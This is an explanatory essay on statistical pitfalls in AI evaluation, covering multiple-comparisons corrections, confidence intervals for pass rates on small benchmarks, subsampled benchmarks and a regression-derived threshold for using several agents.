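Correcting the p-value doesn't make the cutoff trustworthy. Holländer and colleagues report that published studies of their breast cancer marker had used 19 different cutoffs, some chosen only because they gave the best result in one dataset. *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs* (2021) measured this instability by drawing 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes from a database of 13,255 people who had taken a questionnaire for postnatal depression. The "optimal" score for flagging someone as possibly depressed ranged from 5 to 17 in samples of 100 people and from 6 to 16 in samples of 200.

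Sometimes even the direction of the effect changes from one sample to another. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* searched for a cutoff in the activity of one gene in three groups of brain tumour patients. In one group, the best cutoff linked high activity to worse survival, with a p-value of 0.0041 that rose to 0.094 after correction. In another, the best cutoff linked high activity to better survival, though the result was not significant. An AI team that repeated its study on eight new tasks could also arrive at the opposite rule.

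The search also distorts the confidence interval around the effect. In Holländer and colleagues' simulations, when there was no real effect, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time. They brought this back to 95% by resampling the patients with replacement, repeating the search in each new sample, and shrinking the estimates towards zero. The corrected intervals were much wider.

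### One test can hide a search

A team that chooses its test after looking at the data has a multiple-comparisons problem even if it runs only one test, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. A p-value describes what would happen in repeated samples, so it depends on what the team would have done with other data. Suppose the team noticed in the table that the gains changed sign with the success rate, and tested only that. If the four tasks with the most files had been the ones that improved, the team would have written a rule about files and tested that instead.

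If a team looks through ten useless features for a perfect one and tests only that, it will have something to report 25% of the time. A team that formally tests all ten has the same rate, because choosing a feature by eye also means checking all ten.

Gelman and Loken compare two 2013 psychology studies of how women's behaviour changes over the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6–14 with all other days and reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and reported that ovulation changed political views in opposite directions for single and married women. Each choice of days was defensible, and a theory about fertility could have fit an effect in all women, an effect in one group or opposite effects in two. Neither team had registered its choices beforehand. Gelman and Loken accept that neither team was fishing for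 results, and regret using the word "fishing" in earlier criticism.

They also consider the reply that a paper should report what its authors found, even if they expected something else. They have some sympathy with this view, but point out that a researcher who takes it can no longer claim that such a result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

Choices about which data to keep work the same way. In *The garden of forking paths*, Rubin (2017) describes a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire because of how it affects the scale's consistency in the current sample. An AI team does something similar when it drops a task because the grader looked unreliable in the current runs.

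Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, tested several such choices on 15,000 simulated experiments with no real effect. Each experiment started with two groups of 20 people, and they counted how often at least one reasonable analysis was significant at the 5% level. The middle column of the table adds a rough equivalent from AI testing.

| Choice the researcher left open | Equivalent in AI testing | False-positive rate |
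|---|---|---|
| Using either of two related outcomes, or their average | Success rate, partial credit or a blend | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 people per group if the first 20 gave no result | Adding tasks until the result is significant | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender, or letting the effect differ by gender | Adjusting for task type, or letting the gain differ by type | 11.7% |
| Reporting all of three conditions or any two | Reporting all of three versions of a tool or any two | 12.6% |
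| All four choices | All four choices | 60.7% |

The false-positive rate in the first row was 9.5%, lower than the 14.3% expected from three independent tests, because the tests were correlated. Two of them used outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, and the third used the average of those outcomes.

To show how this looks in print, Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment and reported that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). They had checked the results after about every ten participants, left a third song out of the report, and adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

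### Three corrections on one list of p-values

A team that can list its tests can correct for the number of them. Suppose the team runs a larger study and tests whether each of five features predicts the gain. It fixes any cutoffs beforehand, so each p-value is valid on its own. The p-values in this table are invented.

| Feature | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
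|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate without the tool | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Number of steps | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Number of files | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Length of instructions | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Number of applications | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction, four features are significant.

Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result, here 0.010. Only the success rate has a p-value low enough to pass. The method keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the tests are correlated.

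Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and always finds at least as many significant results. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The success rate and the number of steps pass. The number of files fails because its p-value of 0.032 is above the threshold of 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The method stops there, so the remaining two features fail too.

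The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among everything the team declares significant. It compares the kth smallest p-value with k × 0.05/5, finds the largest one within its limit, and declares it and all smaller ones significant. Instruction length has the fourth smallest p-value and is the last to pass (0.035 against a limit of 0.040), so four features are significant, including the number of files, which missed its own limit. The method is guaranteed to limit the false discovery rate when the tests are independent and under some kinds of positive correlation.

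A team deploying a single rule should care about the family-wise error rate, because one false finding is enough to make the rule wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg method suits a team choosing features to study further, which can tolerate a few that turn out to be false positives.

If the team searched for the best cutoff on each feature, every p-value in the list is already too small. *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features*, a review of medical imaging research, first used the formula from Altman and colleagues to correct each p-value for the choice of cutoff, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to the corrected p-values.

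None of these corrections can account for unrecorded choices. Simmons and colleagues rejected corrections as a general solution because it is often unclear how many choices contributed to a finding, and because deciding how to adjust for them gives the researcher another choice. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, adds that even a complete count of the analyses performed would not be enough, because the p-value also depends on analyses the researchers would have performed on different data.

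### Why eight tasks leave no room for correction

An exact test compares the observed result with the results from every possible way of assigning the data to the groups, so it doesn't assume a normal distribution. When a team splits eight tasks into two groups of four, there are 70 ways to assign the gains to the groups. The most extreme result and its mirror image are two of these, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/70, or about 0.029.

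The team's table already reaches that floor, because every task below 50% gained and every task above it lost. The much smaller p-value of 0.002 came from a test that assumes the gains are normally distributed.

With two features to test, the Bonferroni limit is 0.025, which is below the smallest p-value that eight tasks split in this way can produce. No result could therefore be significant, however strong the effect or however many runs the team made.

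A more sophisticated correction wouldn't help. If two features divide the tasks differently, each would match perfectly in two of the 70 arrangements, so the chance that either does is 4/70, or 5.7%, which is above 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method also fails, because it would need both p-values to be below 0.05. Two different splits can't both be perfect, and the next smallest p-value is 4/70. The only exception is when the two features divide the tasks identically, in which case the team has made only one comparison.

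Eight tasks can be divided into two groups of four in only 35 ways. If a tool helps on four tasks and hurts on the other four, a team that tries 35 features, each splitting the tasks into a different two groups of four, is certain to find one that perfectly separates the tasks where the tool helps from those where it hurts.

Adding a few tasks quickly lowers the smallest p-value the test can produce. With ten tasks split five against five, the minimum is 2/252, or 0.008, which allows six comparisons under Bonferroni's method. With 12 tasks split six against six, it is 2/924, or 0.002, which allows 23. But the result has to be perfect, or nearly so, to remain significant after correction for that many comparisons. If the test counts only whether the tool helped or hurt, one wrong task on each side of the 12-task split raises the p-value to 0.08.

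A test that uses the full order of the tasks avoids this floor because eight tasks have 40,320 possible orders. But it requires a steady trend across all the tasks, and the team's rank correlation of −0.69 is not significant even without correction for multiple comparisons.

### The objection that correction costs power

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that researchers should not adjust for multiple comparisons, because adjustment protects against false findings only where there is no effect and makes researchers miss more real effects. He also objected to the idea behind adjustment, that chance should be the default explanation for every pattern in a dataset.

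Correcting for the search for a cutoff reduces power. In Holländer and colleagues' simulations with a moderate true effect, the uncorrected search was significant in 91% of studies and the corrected one in 45%. The 91% is inflated, though, because the uncorrected search was also significant in 43% of studies with no effect.

For a deployment rule, we can calculate how much correcting for multiple comparisons lowers the chance of detecting a real correlation, and how many false findings it prevents. Suppose a team tests ten features. One has a true correlation of 0.5 with the gain, and the other nine are uncorrelated with it. The last column gives the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of significant findings.

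| Tasks and method | Chance of finding the real feature | Expected false findings | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tasks, no correction | 23% | 0.45 | 66% |
| 8 tasks, Bonferroni | 6% | 0.045 | 44% |
| 29 tasks, no correction | 80% | 0.45 | 36% |
| 29 tasks, Bonferroni | 50% | 0.045 | 8% |

Rothman's objection is right about the second row. With eight tasks, correction removes nearly all of the study's power, and almost half of the few remaining findings are still false. But leaving out the correction is no better, because two in three findings are then false, and low power exaggerates the effects in the true ones.

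The correction helps much more with 29 tasks, where it reduces the share of false findings from 36% to 8%. Correcting for ten features while keeping 80% power takes about 47 tasks, or about 60% more. I think that is a reasonable increase for a rule that will determine how a system is used. Rothman's advice makes more sense for a team that only wants ideas to test next, since the next study will rule out the false leads.

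Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima offered another answer in 2012, in a paper on why researchers usually don't have to worry about multiple comparisons. They recommended partial pooling, which estimates all the effects together in one model and pulls each towards their common average. Noisy estimates move furthest. In the simplest case, the pooled estimate is

average + [τ²/(τ² + s²)] × (estimate − average)

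where s is the standard error of the individual estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects.

Suppose a team tests ten categories of office work with three tasks in each. The average gain across categories is zero, but one category shows a gain of 20 points. If gains within a category have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for each category's average is 20/√3, or 11.5. If the true category averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, partial pooling gives the category's own result a weight of 25/(25 + 133) = 0.16. The estimate shrinks from 20 points to about 3, with a 95% interval from −6 to 12, and the team would have little reason to write a rule for that category. Partial pooling changes the estimate as well as the standard of proof, while Bonferroni's method changes only the standard of proof.

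The pooled estimate depends heavily on τ. If the true averages varied by 20 points instead of 5, the estimate for the same category would be 15. Researchers can estimate τ from the data when a study has many categories, but eight tasks provide very little information about it, so the team would have to choose a value based on earlier research or judgement. Simmons and colleagues make a related complaint about Bayesian methods in general, that choosing a prior gives researchers another decision to adjust after seeing the results.

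Partial pooling also works only on the comparisons included in the model. If the team tries ten features and models only the one that looked best, the other nine can't help shrink its estimate. Gelman (2014), in *In one of life’s horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*, discussed the 2012 paper alongside his later work on forking paths and said he now spends a lot of time worrying about multiple comparisons.

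## Completed benchmark records: decisions from pass rates on a few dozen tasks

A company may decide before testing that it will release an agent only if the agent passes more than half of a fixed set of tasks. Because the company chose both the feature (the pass rate) and the threshold (50%) in advance, it has no multiple comparisons to correct for. It still has to judge from a few dozen tasks whether the agent's true pass rate is above 50%.

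### Three intervals for one pass rate

Suppose an agent attempts each of N tasks once and passes a share p of them. The usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

This normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. With few tasks, it can give absurd results. If an agent passes eight tasks out of eight, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has no width, even though eight successes don't prove that the agent never fails. If it passes seven, the interval extends to 110%.

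The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, takes each possible true rate in turn and works out the standard error that rate would imply. It includes every rate for which p is no more than 1.96 of those standard errors away. With z = 1.96, the two ends are

[p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior treats every true pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before the test. After s passes and f failures, the plausible rates follow a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, and the 95% interval covers the middle 95% of it.

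| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian, even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 100% to 100% | 68% to 100% | 66% to 99.7% |
| 7 of 8 | 65% to 110% | 53% to 98% | 52% to 97% |
| 6 of 12 | 22% to 78% | 25% to 75% | 25% to 75% |
| 21 of 45 | 32% to 61% | 33% to 61% | 33% to 61% |

The choice of method hardly matters with 45 tasks and a pass rate near one half, but it matters a great deal when there are few tasks or the pass rate is close to 0 or 100%.

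Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often different kinds of 95% interval contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%, simulated 200 tests of each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and repeated this five times. The normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often in smaller tests. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at every size.

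Under the same assumption, a test of eight tasks is equally likely to end with any number of passes from 0 to 8, so two tests in nine end with all passes or all failures. In those cases the normal interval has no width and misses the true rate. Averaged over all nine outcomes, the normal interval contains the true rate 73% of the time and the Wilson interval 95%.

Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results with replacement, also fell short in the simulations. They can't fix the worst case, when all eight results are passes, because every resample also contains eight passes and the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues found the same faults in real results from a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15, where some error bars had no width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

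The simulation favours the Bayesian interval because the true accuracies were drawn from the uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew mostly high or mostly low accuracies instead, the Bayesian interval still generally did at least as well as the normal one. They decline to name a sample size above which the normal approximation is safe, because the threshold depends on the data and the better methods are just as easy to use.

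Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests whose questions came in groups, as in Miller's reading test. In small tests, intervals that used Miller's correction for grouping still had the wrong coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every test size. Here too, the model matched the way they had generated the data.

### The 50% threshold in a system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report released with the model in November 2025, contains a threshold of this kind. The threshold was a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials, on 45 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source Python projects. Each problem was estimated to take a software engineer at least an hour. The model solved 21 of the 45, or 46.7%, which Anthropic described as just below the threshold.

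If we treat the 45 problems as a sample of hard software problems, the interval is 33% to 61%. The interval would have included 50% for any result from 16 to 29 problems solved. With the even prior, the probability that the model's true rate is above 50% is about one in three. Telling 46.7% from 50% with 80% power would take about 1,770 problems.

This interval is calculated by scoring each problem as a pass or fail. Averaging over ten trials could make it somewhat narrower, while similarities between problems from the same project could make it wider.

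Anthropic used these 45 problems to measure the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take 2 to 8 hours. The problems are an imperfect sample of those tasks, since they are all in Python and the cutoff for including them was only that they need more than one hour. No interval accounts for that mismatch. If the rule concerned only these 45 problems, the only uncertainty would be variation from run to run, and with ten trials per problem the interval would extend at most 4.6 points either side.

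The threshold had only a small role in the decision about Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic called it a checkpoint and aimed, by the time a model reached it, to have met or nearly met its ASL-3 security standard (one tier of its safety rules) and to better understand the risks of more capable models. The decision depended more on whether Claude Opus 4.5 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

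One of the main tests for that capability was a suite of research tasks. Anthropic had set 0.6 as the score below which it could confidently rule the capability out, and had said that higher scores would need closer scrutiny. The model scored 0.604. Anthropic then relied partly on a survey of 18 staff who had each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research. None of them believed it had reached the capability threshold, and Anthropic concluded that it had not.

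A small sample can be enough when the result is far from the threshold, as it was in the survey. Anthropic's rule required that fewer than half of the participants think the model could replace a junior researcher. None of the 18 participants thought so, which gives a Wilson interval of 0 to 18%, well below one half. The survey's weakness is its selection of participants. Anthropic recruited mainly from the 30 staff who used its coding tool most, and they may judge the model differently from other researchers.

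thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on the card, calls the decision to keep the model at ASL-3 non-trivial, and reports that Anthropic expected to treat later models as having reached the next level for autonomy. By 2026, the company's summaries rested on comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise judges that model to be no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed.

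Comparing two models removes the need to choose an absolute threshold, but the result is still subject to sampling error. Suppose an older model solves 21 of 45 problems and a newer one solves 25. If 12 problems were solved by only one model, eight by the newer and four by the older, the coin-toss test gives a p-value of 0.39.

Fixed thresholds are easier to interpret when each score has an interval and the researchers record when they chose each comparison. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that try to detect failures in AI agents' work. It compared 40 early-warning scores with a fixed threshold of 0.70 and gave a 95% interval for each. The researchers chose half of those comparisons before scoring and the other half, which they label exploratory, after seeing the scores. They report 138 comparisons in all without correcting for multiple testing, so about seven would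 look significant by chance even if there were no real differences.

### How much of a benchmark gives the same verdict

Huang replayed completed benchmarks to compare pairs of leaderboard entries, each a model together with its prompt, tools and other software. Both systems in a pair had pass or fail results on the same tasks, and Huang recorded which one did better on the full benchmark. Huang then revealed the results a few tasks at a time, in 500 different orders for most benchmarks, to see how early the same verdict would have emerged.

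At each stage, the rule resampled the results so far 200 times. It declared a winner only if no more than 5% of the resamples pointed the other way, and only if the revealed tasks included a proportionate number from every group, such as every software project. Otherwise it left the comparison unresolved. Huang counted a share of the tasks as sufficient if it met three targets:

- wrong verdicts in at most 5% of cases, in each direction
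- verdicts reached without the required mix of tasks in at most 5% of cases
- unresolved comparisons in at most 25% of cases

The four benchmarks were AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps by writing code; tau-bench, where they use tools to serve customers; and SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, where they fix software. The last three columns show the share of tasks that met all the targets when one system had to beat the other by any margin, by more than 5 points, or by more than 10 points.

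| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of systems | Any margin | Over 5 points | Over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 153 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 278 | 6 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 496 | 78 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | about 300 | 276 | not by 95% | 55% | 35% |

Even the smallest of these shares is far more than a dozen tasks. In AppWorld, 15% is 88 tasks, and in tau-bench, 25% is 70. The tau-bench figure is the least reliable because its six pairs come from only four systems.

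Requiring a larger margin helps on SWE-bench Lite because, when two systems have nearly equal pass rates, it is hard to tell which is better but easy to show that neither leads by more than 10 points.

Some benchmarks need so many tasks because comparisons remain unresolved with fewer. On SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks was enough to meet the targets for wrong verdicts and task mix, but 94% of comparisons remained unresolved. Huang counts unresolved comparisons in the denominator of the error rate, so a rule that leaves almost all comparisons unresolved will have a very low error rate. On SWE-bench Lite, 56% of comparisons were unresolved after a quarter of the tasks and 27% after 95% of them.

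The rule can fail to give a verdict even after 95% of a benchmark has run, because the resampling treats the completed tasks as a sample from an endless supply and doesn't account for how few remain. Suppose 285 of 300 tasks have run, and system A has won 35 of the tasks where the two disagree while B has won 25. About 11% of resamples would put A level or behind, so the rule gives no verdict. Yet to catch up on the full benchmark, B would have to win at least ten more of the last 15 tasks than A does. The rule is therefore more cautious than it needs to be for predicting the benchmark's own result.

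The required share also depends on the other settings. When Huang relaxed the task-mix requirement by one task per group, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough for a verdict at any margin. On AppWorld, allowing up to 10% of resamples to give the opposite result reduced the required share from 15% to 10%, while allowing only 2% raised it to 25%.

Choosing the cheapest tasks did much worse. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost 12% as much as the full set but never contained the required mix of tasks. When the rule had to give a verdict anyway, it missed four of the five cases where one system led by more than 5 points on the full benchmark, and both cases where the lead was more than 10.

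A decision that matches the full benchmark's result can still be wrong about new tasks. Running every task reproduces that result by definition, even if the benchmark has only eight tasks. In the example of systems A and B, A leads by about 3 points. Even if the lead and the rate of disagreement stayed the same over all 300 tasks, a 95% interval for the difference on new tasks would extend about 5 points on either side, so the full benchmark would not establish that A is better.

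### Small task sets that preserve rankings but not scores

Huang's replay mostly reveals tasks at random within groups. Another approach is to choose the tasks that best separate the agents. A task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't help rank them. In a standard model of test questions, the information a task gives about agents' ability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they pass it. This is highest when p is 50%.

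Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, turned this into a rule of testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. On the seven of the study's eight benchmarks that had enough tasks in this range, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Averaged over all the tests, the rank correlation between agents' scores on the reduced set and on the full benchmark was 0.91, compared with 0.82 for random sets of the same size and 0.64 for the hardest tasks.

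The reduced set predicted agents' actual scores less well than their rankings. Ndzomga measured score prediction with R², the share of the variation in full scores that the predictions account for. Across five ways of choosing which agents to predict, the rank correlation was 0.90 to 0.96, while R² was 0.54 to 0.90. These figures are biased upward because they use whichever task-selection method did best on each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods, the rank correlation was 0.85 to 0.91 and R² was 0.46 to 0.74.

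A ranking of agents is not enough to decide whether one of them meets a pass-rate threshold. In an invented example, a benchmark has 60 tasks, and an agent passes 12 of the 20 that are of middling difficulty, or 60%. If the other 40 are 10 easy tasks that it passes and 30 hard ones that it fails, its full score is 22/60, or 37%. If they are 30 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, its full score is 42/60, or 70%. A company with a 50% threshold would reject the agent in the first case and accept it in the second. The ranking of agents would be the same in both cases, provided every agent passes all the easy tasks and fails all the hard ones.

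Anyone who knows the mix of tasks can convert the reduced score into an estimated full score, and Ndzomga did this by fitting a regression to earlier agents. The conversion became unreliable for agents unlike those in the fit, such as those built on unfamiliar scaffolds (the software that manages a model's tools and memory). Ndzomga therefore recommends reporting only rankings from a reduced set, and advises against the method for claims about absolute capability. If models suddenly improve, the tasks of middling difficulty can also become easy, which requires going back to the full benchmark.

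A reduced set is even less suitable for finding a rule based on difficulty, such as the planning-tool rule, because its narrow range of success rates weakens any correlation between success rate and gain.

Ndzomga tested the rule of keeping tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% on only eight benchmarks, so the rule itself rests on a small sample. It beat the average random set on seven benchmarks and tied on one (p = 0.016 on the coin-toss test). Compared with keeping the easiest tasks, it did better on six, worse on one and tied on one (p = 0.125). The results therefore support the rule fairly well over random selection, but not over choosing easy tasks. Ndzomga describes the 30–70% band as a practical choice and says theory would allow others.

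To explain why easy tasks did so well, Ndzomga reports that across the eight benchmarks, the performance gap between the easy and middling sets tended to be smaller when they shared more tasks (correlation −0.71, p = 0.048). With only eight benchmarks, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.94 to −0.01. The direction is hardly in doubt, because two identical sets must perform identically, but the strength of the relation is very uncertain.

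### Agreement between benchmarks over a few models

A team that has tested a rule on one benchmark may want to know whether another benchmark would give the same result. Researchers often check this by ranking a set of models on both benchmarks and calculating the correlation between the two rankings. The sample size for that correlation is the number of models, regardless of how many questions each benchmark has.

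Perlitz and colleagues advise using at least ten models when correlating benchmarks, because correlations from smaller sets change substantially depending on which models are included. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites this advice and uses 15 models. When two benchmarks are unrelated, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models. That gives 0.38 for eight models and 0.27 for 15. An error of 0.27 is small enough to tell strong agreement from none.

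Ten models still allow only a rough estimate of the correlation between two benchmarks. For an observed correlation of 0.80, Fisher's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.95 with ten models and 0.67 to 0.88 with 50. These intervals assume the models are independent, which is doubtful when one company trains several of them or one model is adapted from another.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend using models at different levels of performance, and *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* includes both a small Llama model and GPT-5.6 Sol. A wide range of models, like a wide range of tasks, raises the correlation between benchmarks, because almost any two tests will rank a very weak model below a very strong one. A high correlation may therefore be little evidence that the benchmarks agree on models that perform similarly, which are the comparisons a buyer cares about.

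Recent work does not always follow the advice. *BenchBrowser* (2026) uses eight models to check whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same ability agree with each other. All eight are fairly small, and two belong to the same Llama 3.1 family. With eight models, as with eight tasks, a rank correlation below about 0.74 is not significant, so it is poor evidence that two benchmarks disagree.

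Noisy scores also weaken these correlations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares 56 benchmarks, excludes those with unreliable model rankings before calculating correlations.

Even in a large table of results, two benchmarks may have few models in common. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses BenchPress, a collection that covers 83 models and 49 benchmarks but has only 33.8% of the possible scores. If the missing scores were scattered at random, two benchmarks would share about nine models (0.338² × 83). The paper concludes that too few models share scores to estimate the correlations between benchmarks well.

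*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests whether the known scores in BenchPress can predict the missing ones. It hides half of each model's scores at random, predicts them from the rest, and repeats this ten times. For 35 of the 49 benchmarks, the median error was below 15% of the true score. That may be accurate enough to decide which benchmarks to run next. But for a model that really scores 50%, a 15% error is 7.5 points, and half of the errors are larger than the median, so a company with a 50% threshold would still have to run the benchmark.

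## A controlled experiment that produced a rule: one agent or several

The advice to use several agents only where one agent succeeds less than 45% of the time comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google and MIT. The researchers kept the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same and varied the model and the way agents worked together. This is a much better experiment than the invented team's, but the rule is still based on six benchmarks.

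### Five architectures on six benchmarks

The experiment compared a single agent with four kinds of multi-agent system, each with three or four agents:

- independent agents, which work separately before the system merges their answers
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator hands out the work and checks it
- a decentralised team, whose agents debate as equals
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct exchange between agents

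Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ran in these architectures. The models ranged from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A configuration is one model in one architecture on one benchmark. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, covered four benchmarks and 180 configurations. A revision added two benchmarks with eight models each, for a total of 260 configurations. The journal version is Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

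The table orders the benchmarks by single-agent success, averaged over models. The last column gives the change in percentage points for the worst and best multi-agent architectures. The figures for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are averages over the eight models, and the others come from the first version.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Single agent | Change with several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
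| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 20 | 31% | −6 to +2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 100 | 32% | −11 to +3 |
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 50 | 35% | +20 to +28 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 20 | 49% | −6 to −1 |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 100 | 57% | −40 to −22 |
| WorkBench | Office work | 100 | 63% | −7 to +4 |

Kim and colleagues report these changes relative to the single agent's score. The largest gain was 80.8%, for centralised teams on the finance tasks, where success rose from about 35% to 63%. The largest loss was 70%, for independent agents on PlanCraft, where success fell from 57% to 17%. The paper's first version gives the average change across all teams and benchmarks as −3.5%, with a 95% interval from −18.6% to +25.7%. The middle of that interval is +3.5%, so the minus sign is probably a misprint. Either way, the average was near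 zero, as in the invented example, and a useful rule would have to explain the variation around it.

Two benchmarks, Finance-Agent and PlanCraft, supply nearly all of the pattern in the table. Using the best multi-agent architecture on each of the six benchmarks, the correlation between single-agent success and the gain is −0.50, and Fisher's interval runs from −0.93 to 0.53. Without those two benchmarks, the correlation is 0.07.

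Those two benchmarks also differ in how easily the work can be divided. Kim and colleagues explain the finance result by noting that agents can study revenue, costs and competitors in parallel. In PlanCraft, every crafting step changes the inventory that the next step depends on. A rule to use several agents when the work splits into separate parts would therefore fit these two benchmarks as well as a rule based on single-agent success. The experiment doesn't show which rule is better, because it has no benchmark where a single agent does well on work that splits as easily as the finance tasks, and none where it does badly on work as strictly sequential as PlanCraft.

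### Where the 45% comes from

The threshold comes from a regression, an equation that predicts each configuration's success rate. It has 19 terms, which include the model's general capability, the number of tools, the number of agents and the single agent's success rate. Each predictor is on a standardised scale, where 0 is its average and 1 is one standard deviation above the average. Two of the terms produce the threshold:

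predicted success = … + b₁A + b₂(S × A) + …

A is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, and S is the single agent's success rate. Raising A by one unit changes predicted success by b₁ + b₂S. In the six-benchmark version, b₁ is 0.040 and b₂ is −0.236, so adding agents helps when S is low and hurts when S is high. The change is zero at

S* = −b₁/b₂ = 0.040/0.236 = 0.170

That is 0.170 standard deviations above the average single-agent success rate, which Kim and colleagues convert to a raw success rate of about 45%.

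The conversion looks slightly off. In the first version, the threshold was 0.154 standard deviations above the average single-agent success rate of 46.6%, so it had to be higher than 46.6%. Adding the two new benchmarks lowers the average to about 44.6%, which puts the threshold between 47% and 49% for any plausible standard deviation (12 to 25 points).

A difference of a few points is small compared with the statistical uncertainty. The 95% interval for b₁ runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data do not show whether adding agents helps or hurts at an average success rate. The threshold is calculated by dividing b₁ by b₂, so it is uncertain too. Even if b₂ were exactly −0.236, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it, or from 38% to 58% with a standard deviation of 20 points.

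But b₂ is uncertain too. Its ordinary p-value of 0.004 implies a standard error of about 0.08. If the errors in the two coefficients are independent, Fieller's method gives an interval of 37% to 65% for the threshold, compared with 13% to 88% for the invented team's. The paper reports only a threshold of about 45%, without an interval.

The formula also assumes that adding agents changes nothing else in the equation, but in the experiment other things always changed. By the paper's overhead measure, independent agents used 58% more computing effort than a single agent, and hybrid teams used 515% more. Overhead has its own terms in the regression, so the ratio of b₁ to b₂ does not mark the point where a real team and a single agent perform equally well. That point would differ between architectures.

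### What changed when two benchmarks were added

| Measure | Four benchmarks | Six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Coefficient for number of agents (b₁) | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| Coefficient for its interaction with single-agent success (b₂) | −0.408 | −0.236 |
| Threshold, in standard deviations above average | 0.154 | 0.170 |
| R² on the data used for fitting | 0.589 | 0.463 |
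| R² on held-out configurations | 0.513 | 0.373 |
| Best architecture chosen correctly | 87% | 87% |

The interaction behind the rule shrank by 42%. The first estimate may have been inflated, as estimates that stand out in small samples usually are, or the new benchmarks may differ from the old ones. Replacing the general measure of model capability with one closer to the tasks raised the held-out R² from 0.373 to 0.413, still below the original 0.513.

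The threshold barely moved because b₁ and b₂ shrank by similar proportions. This small change is weak evidence that the threshold is stable, since 180 of the 260 configurations are the same in both versions.

### Six benchmarks in 260 rows

The regression has 260 rows, but they come from six benchmarks, so the sample size for a rule about new kinds of work is six. Each benchmark has a single tool count, for example, ranging from two on Terminal-Bench to 16 on WorkBench.

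The coordination measures have a similar limitation. The regression gives each architecture a single value for overhead, message density, redundancy, efficiency and error amplification (how much a team multiplies a single agent's errors). Five architectures allow only four independent comparisons, too few to separate the effects of these five measures and the number of agents from one another. The threshold depends on that separation because b₁ is supposed to be the effect of the number of agents alone. The efficiency measure also includes the success rate, which the equation predicts.

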